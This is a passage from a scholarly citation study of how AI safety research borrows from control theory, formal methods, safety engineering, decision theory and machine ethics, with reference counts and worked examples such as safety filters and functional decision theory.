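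False labels would tend to make an older field look better integrated than it is. As with a classifier that labels references, even a 2% error rate would distort the results, since it would add 78 wrongly labelled people to the 100 real ones in the example. Those 78 are AI safety researchers who would collaborate much like the rest, but their links would count as links between the two fields. Missing histories could hide real ties. Reading the CVs of fifty labelled and fifty unlabelled authors would give a rough estimate of both error rates. It would also identify people who brought ideas from an older field when they changed careers but never wrote a paper with their former colleagues.

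## Checking the ties to control theory, formal methods and safety engineering

The published co-authorship networks can't show ties to control theory, formal methods or safety engineering, so the evidence has to come from reference lists and experts. That evidence varies widely by field. Robotics papers on safe learning cite control theory openly and often, while the AI safety papers counted so far rarely do. The way researchers choose their corpora distorts the evidence most for formal methods. Safety engineers complain that AI safety researchers ignore them, yet one of their tools, the safety case, has caught on in AI safety.

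### Control theory

The best signs of control theory in a reference list are technical terms that few other fields use. One is the Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number, a bit like its energy, and if that number keeps falling, the system settles down. Others are the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get to, and the barrier function, which marks the edge of a safe region so that a controller can keep the system inside it. The textbooks *Nonlinear Systems* by Hassan Khalil and *Robust and Optimal Control* by Kemin Zhou, John Doyle and Keith Glover are also good signs.

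A term search could completely miss an idea that AI research took from control theory, because reinforcement learning researchers have their own names for much of what control engineers study. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) translates between the two vocabularies. A control engineer's controller is called a policy in reinforcement learning. The cost that a control engineer minimises corresponds, at step k, to −γᵏr, where r is the reward that a reinforcement learning researcher maximises and γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less.

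Brunke and colleagues review ways for robots to learn without breaking safety rules, and they cite control theory heavily. Of their 156 references, 38 appeared in control journals, conference proceedings or books. Roughly 70 count as control theory if judged by topic, the rule used for the two AI safety lists earlier.

At least one of these references is clearly a case of borrowing, because the citing team built the method it cited. In a simulation, an imperfect learned controller balancing a pole on a cart broke the limits set for it. When the team added a filter, based on a 2018 control paper, that could overrule the controller's commands, the cart and pole stayed within the limits. The filter was most active close to those limits.

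In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) try to extend the same kind of filter to chatbots and other generative AI. The table compares their references and those of the robotics review with the two AI safety lists.

| Reference list | Entries | On control theory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues, on robots that learn safely | 156 | About 70 | About 45% |
| Bajcsy and Fisac, from Achiam to Fisac | 34 | 20 | 59% |
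| Amodei and colleagues | 170 | 5 | 2.9% |
| Shah and colleagues, from Abdar to Moore | 436 | 1 | 0.2% |

The first two papers come from people who set out to combine control theory with AI, so the papers' shares are probably close to the maximum. It is also doubtful that the robotics review belongs in any AI safety corpus. It appeared in a journal of control and robotics, which the conference-based corpora don't cover. The review cites two sets of test problems from AI companies, DeepMind's "AI safety gridworlds" and a benchmark from OpenAI, but not "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

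Many of the control theory citations are to work by one control engineer, Claire Tomlin, and her collaborators. She co-wrote seven of the 20 control entries in Bajcsy and Fisac's list, nine of those in the robotics review and two of the five in "Concrete Problems". She also seems to have co-written the only control entry in the 2025 list, a paper on robot navigation. (That list gives it as a preprint, while the robotics review gives what looks like the same paper as a control conference paper, so a count by venue would include only the robotics review's citation.) Three of the four papers cite a 2005 article on reachable sets by Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Tomlin, which makes it a far better marker than anything by Maxwell. But a control theory count that depends this much on one circle of researchers is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

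#### What a safety filter borrows

Bajcsy and Fisac start from a problem that control engineers know well, which is that an action can be harmless now and still make a disaster unavoidable. A car that speeds up towards stationary traffic hits nothing at first, but after a few seconds braking can no longer prevent a crash. In their chatbot example, a child asks for help preparing food. If the chatbot suggests putting the food in a bowl, the child may choose a metal one and put it in the microwave.

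A safety filter has three parts. A fallback policy is designed only to avoid disaster. A monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the AI's proposed action, however the person might plausibly respond. If it wouldn't, an intervention rule replaces the action, for example by having the chatbot ask for a microwave-safe bowl.

The calculation behind an ideal filter treats the person as an opponent in a game. Leaving out uncertainty about what the AI will observe, it is

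V(z) = max over a, min over h, of min{ℓ(z), V(z′)}

Here z is the present state, ℓ(z) is its distance from disaster, a is the AI's action, h is the person's response and z′ is the state that follows. V is the smallest distance that will ever occur if the AI acts as well as possible against the worst plausible responses. Suppose the distance is now 5. At worst, one action leads to a state with a V of −1 and another leads to a state with a V of 2. The present state then has a V of 2, so it is safe, but the filter has to block the first action.

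This is a form of the Isaacs equation, for which Bajcsy and Fisac cite 1954 work by Rufus Isaacs. They also write that they would rather build on existing safety filters than reinvent them. Few cases of borrowing are this clear, because the citation, the mathematics and the stated intention all agree.

The same paper suggests that the method had not reached language models by 2024. It says that safety filters had existed only for physical systems, whose state is a short list of positions and speeds, and claims to be the first to extend the mathematics to AI safety generally. It describes the dominant approach as fine-tuning a model to agree better with examples or feedback from people.

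Part of the gap may exist because the groups want different kinds of safety. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint: hard constraints must always hold, probabilistic ones must hold with at least a given probability, and soft ones only carry a penalty when the system breaks them. Training a model on human ratings is closest to the soft kind. Someone who works only on that training has less reason to cite a stability theorem, even if they know the theorem.

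#### Perrier's claim

Perrier (2025) makes the broadest claim about this gap in *Out of Control*. He writes that much alignment research is confined to observations about specific models and lacks the formal treatment common in control theory, and that direct use of the theory is "often implicit or absent". He argues for this without counting references.

The two AI safety reference lists are consistent with what Perrier says, but two papers are very weak support for a claim about a whole field. "Implicit" is also hard to test, because a low citation count would fit his claim whether alignment researchers used control theory without saying so or did not use it.

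Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment papers cite control theory less than other papers on language models do. The term map in *AI Safety for Everyone* has a control cluster, but that cluster concerns reinforcement learning, so it doesn't answer the question. Someone could get a first answer by taking a few hundred papers of each kind from the same year, searching their references for the markers above, and reading the hits.

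### Formal methods

Good markers for formal methods include the terms "model checking", "theorem prover" and "temporal logic" (a notation for rules about the order of events, such as "the robot never enters before the door is open"). Papers from the conference Computer Aided Verification are another marker. The word "verification" alone is too common to be useful.

Even the robotics review has only one reference that clearly belongs here, a 2018 paper on shielding by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues. A shield is a program derived from a temporal-logic rule. It stops a learning agent from taking any action that would break the rule.

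A shield does nearly the same job as a safety filter, though the shield comes from logic and the filter from the study of reachable sets. The two lines of research have since overlapped. For example, Bajcsy and Fisac cite a 2021 control conference paper by Osbert Bastani on "model predictive shielding". If an AI safety paper describes such a monitor without citing anything, the idea could therefore have come from either field.

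#### Why verification papers go missing

Neural network verification is the most obvious link between formal methods and AI, but much of this work may never enter an AI safety corpus. A 2019 paper by Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues, also cited in the robotics review, is a typical borderline case. It estimates Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the constant is 2 and the network gives an image a score of 0.7. If the input changes by at most 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.2, so it can't drop below 0.5. This holds for every change up to that size, including those nobody has tested.

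The paper's title mentions Lipschitz constants and deep neural networks but not safety, so a title search for safety terms would miss it. The 2020 database would probably leave it out unless the paper's authors had written about advanced AI, and Silva and Oduro's definition would put it under reliability. Juric and colleagues had no query for verifiability. A low count of formal methods in any of these corpora would partly reflect the omission of such papers.

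#### "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI"

The best-known formal methods proposal within AI safety is "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the formal methods researcher Sanjit Seshia. They want an AI system to come with a mathematical model of the world it acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model.

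Counting how many of the AI safety papers that cite Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the older verification literature would be more useful than counting the references to formal methods in Dalrymple and colleagues' own paper. Shah and colleagues cite both. If most papers cite only Dalrymple and colleagues, formal methods are reaching the field second-hand. Counting the paper's own references would be easy, but the result would be hard to generalise because people who propose to prove that AI is safe will naturally cite research on proofs.

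A low count could also mean that the methods don't yet work on the systems in question. An alignment researcher could know the verification literature well and still find little in it to use. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that, for the foreseeable future, learned systems will allow only statistical assurances. These are weaker than the guarantees in some other engineering fields, which rule out catastrophic failure as long as the stated assumptions hold. Amodei and colleagues had a similar reservation in 2016.

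### Safety engineering

The markers for safety engineering include Leveson's and Perrow's books and terms such as "hazard analysis", "fault tree", "safety case" and "goal structuring notation", a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. The word "safe" is almost useless as a marker. For example, none of the 156 references in the review of safe robot learning clearly belongs to safety engineering. The closest is a review of how to certify machine learning for safety-critical systems.

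A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm. Engineers look for hazards in several ways. In fault tree analysis they start from the harm and work back to its possible causes, while in failure mode and effects analysis they start from the system's parts.

Suppose an AI system recommends drug doses in a hospital. The harm is an overdose, and one hazard is a wrong recommendation that reaches the patient unchecked. The causes might include an error in the model, an out-of-date weight in the patient's record, or a ward so short of staff that nobody reviews the doses. Testing the model thoroughly would address only the first.

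#### The critics

Dobbe (2025) makes essentially this complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts survey the risks of general-purpose AI. Drawing mainly on Leveson, he argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users and the organisations around it, and that AI safety researchers mistake it for the reliability of a model. He finds the mistake understandable because most people in the field trained in computer science or software engineering.

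Dobbe acknowledges that the report calls for system safety approaches, though not in its executive summary or recommendations. His evidence is a close reading of one policy document, so it can't show how often research papers cite safety engineering. A citation wouldn't necessarily address his concern either, since researchers can cite Leveson and still test only the model. Dobbe has also contributed to the control literature himself, and one of the control entries in Bajcsy and Fisac's list is a 2020 paper on power systems that he wrote with Tomlin and others.

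*Unsafe at any AUC* claims that concern about AI safety often comes with the mistaken belief that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety concepts from scratch. Its examples are works by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, published between 2008 and 2021. Three examples can't show how common the belief is, and the newest is five years old. But anyone can easily test the charge against those three works by looking up what they cite.

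In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their experience assessing critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They worry that AI developers' safety frameworks define the system's boundary too narrowly, give too little detail about which risks are tolerable, and rely on methods with no theory strong enough to assure a system's behaviour.

They also point out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques don't scale up to that level. For example, to be 95% confident from testing alone that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, you need about 3,000 consecutive uses without a failure. For less than once in a billion uses, you need about three billion.

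A practising systems safety engineer who has held talks with some AI organisations describes persistent, serious scepticism there about whether the discipline applies to AI, and knows of no meaningful use of it in AI safety. This is one person's account of unnamed organisations, but it suggests that some citations may be missing because people know of the discipline and doubt that it would work for AI. The scepticism is not universal, though. Bloomfield and Rushby presented their paper at a conference held by the UK's AI Safety Institute, and they address questions that the organisers had posed.

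#### The uptake of safety cases

Over the past few years, AI safety researchers have taken up safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent examples. Marie Buhl and colleagues wrote a general proposal for frontier AI (the most capable models), Joshua Clymer and colleagues worked out a case about safeguards against misuse, and Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched one about keeping a language-model agent under control. Buhl, Clymer and Korbak are also among the lead authors of the six safety-case papers in Google DeepMind's 2025 list.

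Many of these documents follow a scheme called claims, arguments, evidence. In a case about hacking, the claim might be that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence would be its failures on simpler hacking tasks, and the argument would explain why a model that fails those tasks would also fail at a serious attack. Arthur Goemans and colleagues have published a template roughly like this.

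The scheme is much better evidence of descent from safety engineering than a word like "risk", because it is a specific tool with a known history in that field. One route into AI was through Robin Bloomfield, who worked on the critical-systems paper and also led the work on a set of templates for autonomous systems. The templates use the same scheme, and Lee and colleagues call them influential.

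The content of safety cases has changed more than their form. A traditional safety case assumes that engineers designed the system to a specification and could list its hazards in advance. Developers of large AI models discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may later update the model without telling the company that uses it. Lee and colleagues therefore consider the traditional logic insufficient on its own. The newer cases rely heavily on tests of what a model can and can't do. An AI safety paper can cite safety engineering as its source and also explain why the older techniques aren't enough.

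#### What the references of safety-case papers contain

Lee and colleagues based their work on a systematic review, and their search comes closer than any other to tracing a safety engineering idea through reference lists. One of their three search routes was backward snowballing, which means going through the references of papers already selected.

| Route | Papers found | Papers selected |
|---|---|---|
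| Keyword search of four digital libraries | 1,235 | 41 |
| Snowballing from nine chosen papers on AI safety | 807 | 36 |
| References of the 41 papers from the keyword search | 1,070 | 46 |

A quality check then removed 11 of the 123 papers, leaving 112. Backward snowballing had found 37% of the 123, so a reviewer who relied only on keywords and seed papers would have missed more than a third of them.

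Some of the 112 studies have nothing to do with AI. The reviewers cite four examples, kept because they set out the principles of structured safety arguments that newer work still relies on. This is direct evidence that the literature on AI safety cases draws partly on older engineering work.

The review is much weaker evidence about AI safety as a whole, because its keyword search required a phrase such as "safety argument", "structured argument" or "goal structuring notation", which almost guaranteed a tie to safety engineering. The reviewers also excluded books.

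The reviewers found 1,070 papers through references and set aside 1,024 of them, mostly because they were not about safety cases for AI. These excluded papers are the most interesting ones for a citation study, since many are presumably works of traditional safety engineering. Sorting all 1,070 by field would show how many came from each field for this one area of AI safety, although the count would need adjusting for works that several papers cite.

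The search ended in August 2025, so it can't include OpenAI's "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", from September 2026. A reader could check it for the same markers, starting with Leveson, Bloomfield and Tim Kelly, whose classification of safety arguments Lee and colleagues treat as basic. If it cites only other AI papers, safety cases for AI will have started to lose their visible link to safety engineering.

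### The evidence by field

None of the direct counts in this table covers a whole AI safety corpus. The first two figures in each row come from the Amodei et al. and Shah et al. lists, and the third comes from the robotics review.

| Field | Direct count | Indirect evidence | Expert claim | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | 5 of 170; 1 of 436; about 70 of 156 | Control cluster on a term map | Alignment research lacks control theory's formal treatment (Perrier) | Rate in other papers on language models |
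| Formal methods | 3 of 170; 2 of 436; 1 of 156 | Corpus rules that tend to exclude verification papers | Only statistical assurances are likely for now (Bajcsy and Fisac) | References of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" and its successors |
| Safety engineering | 0 of 170; 1 of 436, or 7 with AI safety cases; 0 of 156 | Older works among the 112 safety-case studies | AI safety is too focused on models (Dobbe); system boundaries are too narrow (Bloomfield and Rushby) | References of OpenAI's 2026 document |

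## Checking the ties to decision theory and machine ethics

The two AI safety reference lists counted by hand contain hardly any decision theory or machine ethics, probably for different reasons. AI safety researchers have done much of their decision theory on forums, which citation databases rarely cover, while a lot of work that could count as machine ethics is now called value alignment.

### Theory on the forum

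The most detailed evidence of where theoretical work appears dates from 2022, before most of the field's recent growth. Kirchner and colleagues analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They used a language model to turn each item's title and abstract (or a post's opening paragraphs) into a list of numbers representing its content, then used an algorithm to sort the items into five clusters. They named the clusters partly by looking at who had written most in each.

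| Cluster | Items | Most prolific authors | Main outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94) | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32), Paul Christiano (29) | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17), Evan Hubinger (14) | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34), Anca Dragan (29) | arXiv |
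| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19), G. Worley III (11) | Alignment Forum |

The sizes are approximate at best, because they add up to 3,201 while the two sources supplied only 2,845 items. The arXiv collection also grew out of the 2020 database, whose motive test favours work on foundations.

Alignment foundations, the cluster closest to decision theory, covers attempts to formalize the field's basic concepts. The study doesn't report how many of the cluster's items are about decision theory. The five most prolific authors wrote up to 444 of the 988 items, or 45%. The fifth, with 44 items, is known only as "Diffractor", so an analyst can't classify this author by the journals they published in earlier.

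*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a shorter version that the team posted on the forum, describes alignment foundations as "largely disconnected" from the applied clusters. That phrase refers to distances on a map made from text, not from citations. Some of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment closed when the team added more papers.

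A citation database would miss most of this cluster's ties to philosophy, because forum writers usually credit a source with a link or just a name instead of an entry in a reference list. It would cover only citations from the small share of the theory that reaches conferences and journals, such as the 27 agent foundations papers in the 2026 conference tracker.

Kirchner and colleagues collected 1,679 arXiv papers cited by the alignment papers in their dataset, but only to train a classifier to tell alignment research from other work. Sorting those cited papers by field would be useful for machine learning topics but almost useless for decision theory, whose classic works are books and journal articles that predate arXiv.

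The team has released the full text of the forum posts, which would be a better source. Someone could extract every link to a philosophy journal, then search for names such as "Gibbard" or "Joyce" to find mentions without links. This would still show only whom the posts mention, but it would cover far more of the theoretical work than a Scopus search.

### What two decision theory papers cite

Two papers did bring this work to academic philosophers. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a new theory of rational choice, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were both at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduces Ben Levinstein as an academic decision theorist. A co-authorship network would therefore include at least one link between AI safety and decision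 theory.

The new theory is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects you to take only that box. She leaves it empty if she expects you also to take an open box containing $1,000. She is right 99% of the time, and she has already made her prediction.

Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000, so you should take only the closed box. Under causal decision theory, you should consider only what your act can cause. The closed box is already full or empty, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats your choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has, in effect, also run. Under FDT, you should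 choose the output that would have the best results, which is to take only the closed box.

All three theories maximise expected utility. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the formulas, which differ in the probability of a state of the world s when the agent considers an act a:

- Evidential: P(s | a)
- Causal: P(s | do(act = a))
- Functional: P(s | do(output of the decision function = a))

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting a variable from outside, which cuts its link to its normal causes. FDT keeps the causal formula and changes only the variable the agent imagines setting. The mathematics and the citations are both evidence of borrowing, as they are for the safety filter that Bajcsy and Fisac took from control theory.

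The table compares the reference lists with the two counted earlier. It separates academic work from decision theory that came out of the AI safety community.

| Reference list | Entries | Academic decision theory | Decision theory from AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 47 | 24 (51%) | 3 |
| Levinstein and Soares, anonymised manuscript | 21 | 16 (76%) | Removed |
| Amodei and colleagues | 170 | 0 | 1 |
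| Shah and colleagues, Abdar to Moore | 436 | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |

Philosophers who appear in both of the first two lists include Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis, James Joyce, Brian Skyrms, Wolfgang Spohn and Arif Ahmed. Three of the 24 academic works could arguably be excluded: an article on threats by David Gauthier, a 1980 book by Skyrms and a doctoral thesis by Daniel Hintze. Excluding them would lower the share to 45%. These shares are probably close to the maximum, as with the papers that combine control theory and AI.

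More surprisingly, the AI safety researchers who worked on decision theory cited older work, as philosophers do. The median entry in Yudkowsky and Soares's list was 18 years old, compared with about two years in the two AI safety lists.

The anonymised manuscript can mislead anyone who extracts references from whichever file is easiest to find. To conceal who wrote it, the manuscript replaces citations with "citation redacted" in at least four places, including the sentence that names the work FDT generalises. A program would find the citations to philosophers but none of the AI safety sources.

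Even a complete list would leave out part of the theory's history. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, FDT developed partly through "largely unpublished" dialogue among collaborators. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite sources such as a 2009 LessWrong post by Wei Dai and a 2010 report by Yudkowsky, but a journal database is unlikely to contain either.

"Concrete Problems" is indirectly tied to the same philosophers. Its one decision theory reference, Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), cites Nozick, Spohn and Christopher Meacham alongside posts from LessWrong. A study could detect such ties by also collecting the references of each cited work, but it would need a strict baseline because most papers are probably two citations away from almost any large field.

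### What the papers present as new

Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT "entirely new", but they also write that Spohn, Meacham, Dai, Gauthier, Gary Drescher and Yudkowsky himself had explored similar ideas. They say that Joyce's 1999 book influenced the theory and that they borrow a theorem from it. They claim as their own contribution a single rule that handles all the problems without special adjustments. The same paragraph thus claims both continuity with earlier work and limited novelty, and a reader who saw only the word "new" would miss the continuity.

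The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He published an edited version of his report as a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018). One of his complaints was that FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and the proposal in Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, and that the paper mentioned neither. The 2017 reference list also omits both works but includes a later article by Gauthier, so a count by author would record a tie to Gauthier and miss the omission of his book.

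Schwarz also complained that the paper discussed only Pearl's comparatively sketchy version of causal decision theory and ignored almost all the detailed ones. Yet the 2017 list includes works on causal decision theory by Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce, though the journal version may have had a different list. Even so, a paper can devote half its references to an older field and leave a specialist in that field thinking that it hasn't dealt with the literature.

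Schwarz also doubted that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences, and it requires the agent's probabilities to remain consistent when the agent supposes that it chooses some act. FDT asks the agent to suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, which is impossible in much the same way as 7 being even. Schwarz argued that the probabilities may then become inconsistent, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply. If he is right, the citation to Joyce records a real borrowing, but of a result that doesn't work for FDT.

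### Replies from academic philosophy

Schwarz mainly disagreed with what FDT recommends. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. According to FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, since you are already being blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how well its followers do overall, including how often they face blackmail. Schwarz replied that someone already facing the blackmailer does better by paying, but admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

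Philosophers have continued to discuss the theory since the journal published Levinstein and Soares's paper. Kocurek responds to both papers in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* and cites critiques by Schwarz and William MacAskill. He prefers causal decision theory but argues that FDT's problem with impossible suppositions can be solved. Most people don't know exactly what procedure they use to decide, so they can suppose they use a different one without supposing a mathematical falsehood. The harder problem remains for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, and for that case he proposes ways to reason about impossible suppositions.

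*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) also cites Levinstein and Soares, alongside Gibbard and Harper, Joyce, and Nozick. AI safety research and academic decision theory have therefore cited each other. These few examples show that philosophers haven't simply ignored the theory, but not how much attention it has received.

A full count would have to combine several versions of each paper. Kocurek dates Yudkowsky and Soares's paper to 2018, but the preprint appeared in 2017. Levinstein and Soares's paper had a 2017 conference version, and MIRI reported in November 2019 that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version. The count should also include replies such as Schwarz's, because some of the critics Kocurek cites wrote outside journals.

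### Machine ethics and value alignment

Machine ethics has a more awkward relationship with AI safety, and at least one AI safety researcher has rejected it. Roman Yampolskiy's "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach" (2013) argues that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions are misguided and proposes a science of safety engineering for intelligent machines instead.

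A simple citation count would be misleading for a paper like Yampolskiy's, which rejects one older field, machine ethics, in favor of another, safety engineering. Anyone who argues against a field usually has to cite it, so every machine ethics paper in the reference list would add to the apparent tie. The title suggests continuity with safety engineering, but to establish that he borrowed from it, a reader would have to look for works such as Leveson's or Perrow's in the references and see how he used them.

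Other researchers work in both AI alignment and machine ethics. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* distinguishes two meanings of "values": what people happen to want, which a machine can learn by watching them, and ethical principles. Alignment researchers who use the first meaning need data on human choices but no moral theory, while those who use the second face much the same task as machine ethicists.

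The same paper contains a substantial reference to machine ethics. Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed combining ethical principles given directly to a machine with learning from experience. They suggested that a machine might learn ethics through simulated evolution. *Grounding Value Alignment* objects that a norm can evolve without being right, so the machine would be inferring what ought to happen from what does happen. This disagreement shapes the paper's later proposal.

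### Two reviews where the fields meet

Systematic reviews have covered the overlap between the fields from both sides. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* searched seven databases for papers that combined "reinforcement learning" with one of eight phrases, including "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "value alignment". The search returned 605 results, with 172 from Wiley's library and only 16 from Web of Science. The final number of papers is unclear, because the review gives it as 62 in one place and 48 in another.

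The review sorts the papers by ethical theory, which could easily pass for evidence about their sources.

| Ethical approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Values from human experts | 13 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 12 |
| Consequentialism (outcomes) | 11 |
| Virtue ethics (character) | 4 |
| Unspecified | 5 |

But most of the papers didn't state an ethical theory, so the reviewers inferred one from the method. They counted a paper as consequentialist if it didn't explicitly build in rules or norms. They could therefore count a paper as consequentialist just because its program maximised a reward, even if the programmer had never read any consequentialist philosophy.

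For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus for computer science papers up to November 2023 and got 734 results. Screening left 128 papers, and they added 44 from those papers' bibliographies. They analysed 85 of the resulting 172 papers in full.

McKinlay and colleagues found that value alignment is closely related to machine ethics, and that the papers frequently cited a book on moral machines by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. This is the best sign in either review that alignment researchers know the older field. But McKinlay and colleagues give no number for "frequently", and they left bibliographies out of the text they coded.

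Their choices also affected how much machine ethics they could find. After noticing that virtue ethics, the social contract and multi-agent systems were relevant, they ran an extra search for those topics, which probably brought in more philosophical papers. They later excluded papers on the moral status of machines, some of which presumably cited machine ethics heavily.

"Value alignment" can also refer to two rather different literatures. The five most prolific authors in Kirchner and colleagues' value alignment cluster were Armstrong, Byrnes, Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. None is the lead author of any of the 14 papers that McKinlay and colleagues list as most relevant to their themes. (One of the 14 is by Sanneman and Shah, but this Shah is Julie Shah, a roboticist.) A close tie between machine ethics and the papers in Scopus would therefore be little evidence about the posts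 on the Alignment Forum.

### The claim that philosophy is losing ground

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, write that reinforcement learning is "sidelining the philosophical literature that used to play a more central role". They say that researchers tend to treat moral good as one more goal to encode in a reward, and that the standard approach is to let people train the machine or rate its behaviour without asking whether those people's judgements are suitable.

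This is an expert judgement with no citation count to support it. It also isn't independent of the 2024 review, because Marija Slavkovik co-wrote both. The review supports it slightly, since values from human experts formed its largest group, but it can't show a trend because it has no figures for earlier years.

The claim is also easy to misquote. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss machine ethics and value alignment together, and they see moral philosophy, not machine ethics, losing influence. A paper could cite plenty of machine ethics and no moral philosophy, or the reverse, so counting references to machine ethics wouldn't test their claim.

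A fair test of the claim could start with the 49 papers on implementing machine ethics covered in an earlier review by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues. It could compare the share of references to moral philosophy in those papers with the share in the reinforcement learning papers, excluding papers that appear in both collections. If moral philosophy made up 10% of references in the older papers and 2% in the newer ones, the claim would look right. Ordinary reinforcement learning papers could serve as the baseline.

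### Machine ethics is not AI ethics

Machine ethicists ask how to make a machine behave morally, while AI ethicists mostly study whom AI harms. Juric et al. and Roytburg and Miller nevertheless used search terms that put machine ethics under AI ethics.

Counting machine ethics and AI ethics as one field can make a decline in references to machine ethics look like growth. Suppose that 1,000 references from AI safety papers in 2015 include 20 to machine ethics and 10 to AI ethics, and that 1,000 references from papers in 2025 include 10 to machine ethics and 50 to AI ethics. The combined share doubles from 3% to 6%, although references to machine ethics have halved.

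### Different repairs for the two counts

The main way to improve the count for decision theory is to add sources, because many of the citing works are missing from the databases. The cited works are fairly easy to recognise, since readers are unlikely to mistake a paper on Newcomb's problem for machine learning. Adding forum posts would almost certainly increase the number of ties, but it might not increase decision theory's share of all references, since the posts would also add thousands of links to other subjects.

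For machine ethics, adding sources would help less, because the difficulty is deciding which cited works belong to the field. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a machine ethicist would consider a machine aligned with human values an artificial moral agent, even though value alignment researchers don't see themselves as building one. A study that classifies all value alignment papers as machine ethics will overstate how often AI safety research cites the older field, because many of those citations will be to other AI safety papers. But counting only papers that use the older name would miss later work that continues machine ethics under the new one.

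A sensible compromise would be to report separate counts of references to works presented as machine ethics, to value alignment papers that cite those works, and to all other value alignment papers. The second group deserves close reading because AI safety researchers could have picked up ideas from machine ethics through those papers.

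## Why citation and borrowing come apart

Even a complete, correctly classified citation count would show only what AI safety papers cite. How well it measures borrowing depends on why researchers cite, for which sociologists of science have given two main explanations.

### Paying debts or persuading readers

The sociologist Robert Merton saw public recognition by qualified peers as scientists' reward for their discoveries. On this view, authors have a duty to acknowledge the people whose work they use, so a reference list is a fairly accurate record of the work a paper draws on.

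In "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977), G. Nigel Gilbert argued that authors cite articles they recognise as authoritative because these help them justify the validity, novelty and significance of their own results. Their choice of articles also signals which part of the research community they belong to.

Suppose an AI safety paper cites Wiener's *Cybernetics* in its introduction. If Merton is right, the authors took something from the book, and a reader should be able to find it in the rest of the paper. The authors should also cite an obscure technical report if they used one. If Gilbert is right, they cite the book mostly to show reviewers that the topic has a respectable history. The book may not have affected the research, and the authors might cite something else for a different audience. They also have little reason to cite the obscure report, since it wouldn't impress anyone.

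The citation alone fits both accounts, so how the paper goes on to use the cited work is more informative. Bajcsy and Fisac's citation of Isaacs's 1954 work fits Merton's account well, because their safety filter uses a form of the Isaacs equation for its central calculation. Both accounts can also be true of one reference, since someone who relies on a famous theorem has good reason to advertise it. The accounts differ on how many references acknowledge no significant debt.

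### Asking authors what influenced them

Researchers first tried to identify which citations reflect borrowing by reading papers and sorting their references. *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (Moravcsik and Murugesan, 1975) was an early attempt. In such studies, a reference is perfunctory if it acknowledges other work that the paper doesn't really need. The weakness is that an outsider has to guess from the text what the authors needed.

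For *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers published in 2015 and asked each about two works their paper had cited. About 15% completed the survey, and 9,380 people rated 17,154 references. The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" Answers ranged from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without the reference) to 5 (the reference motivated the entire project).

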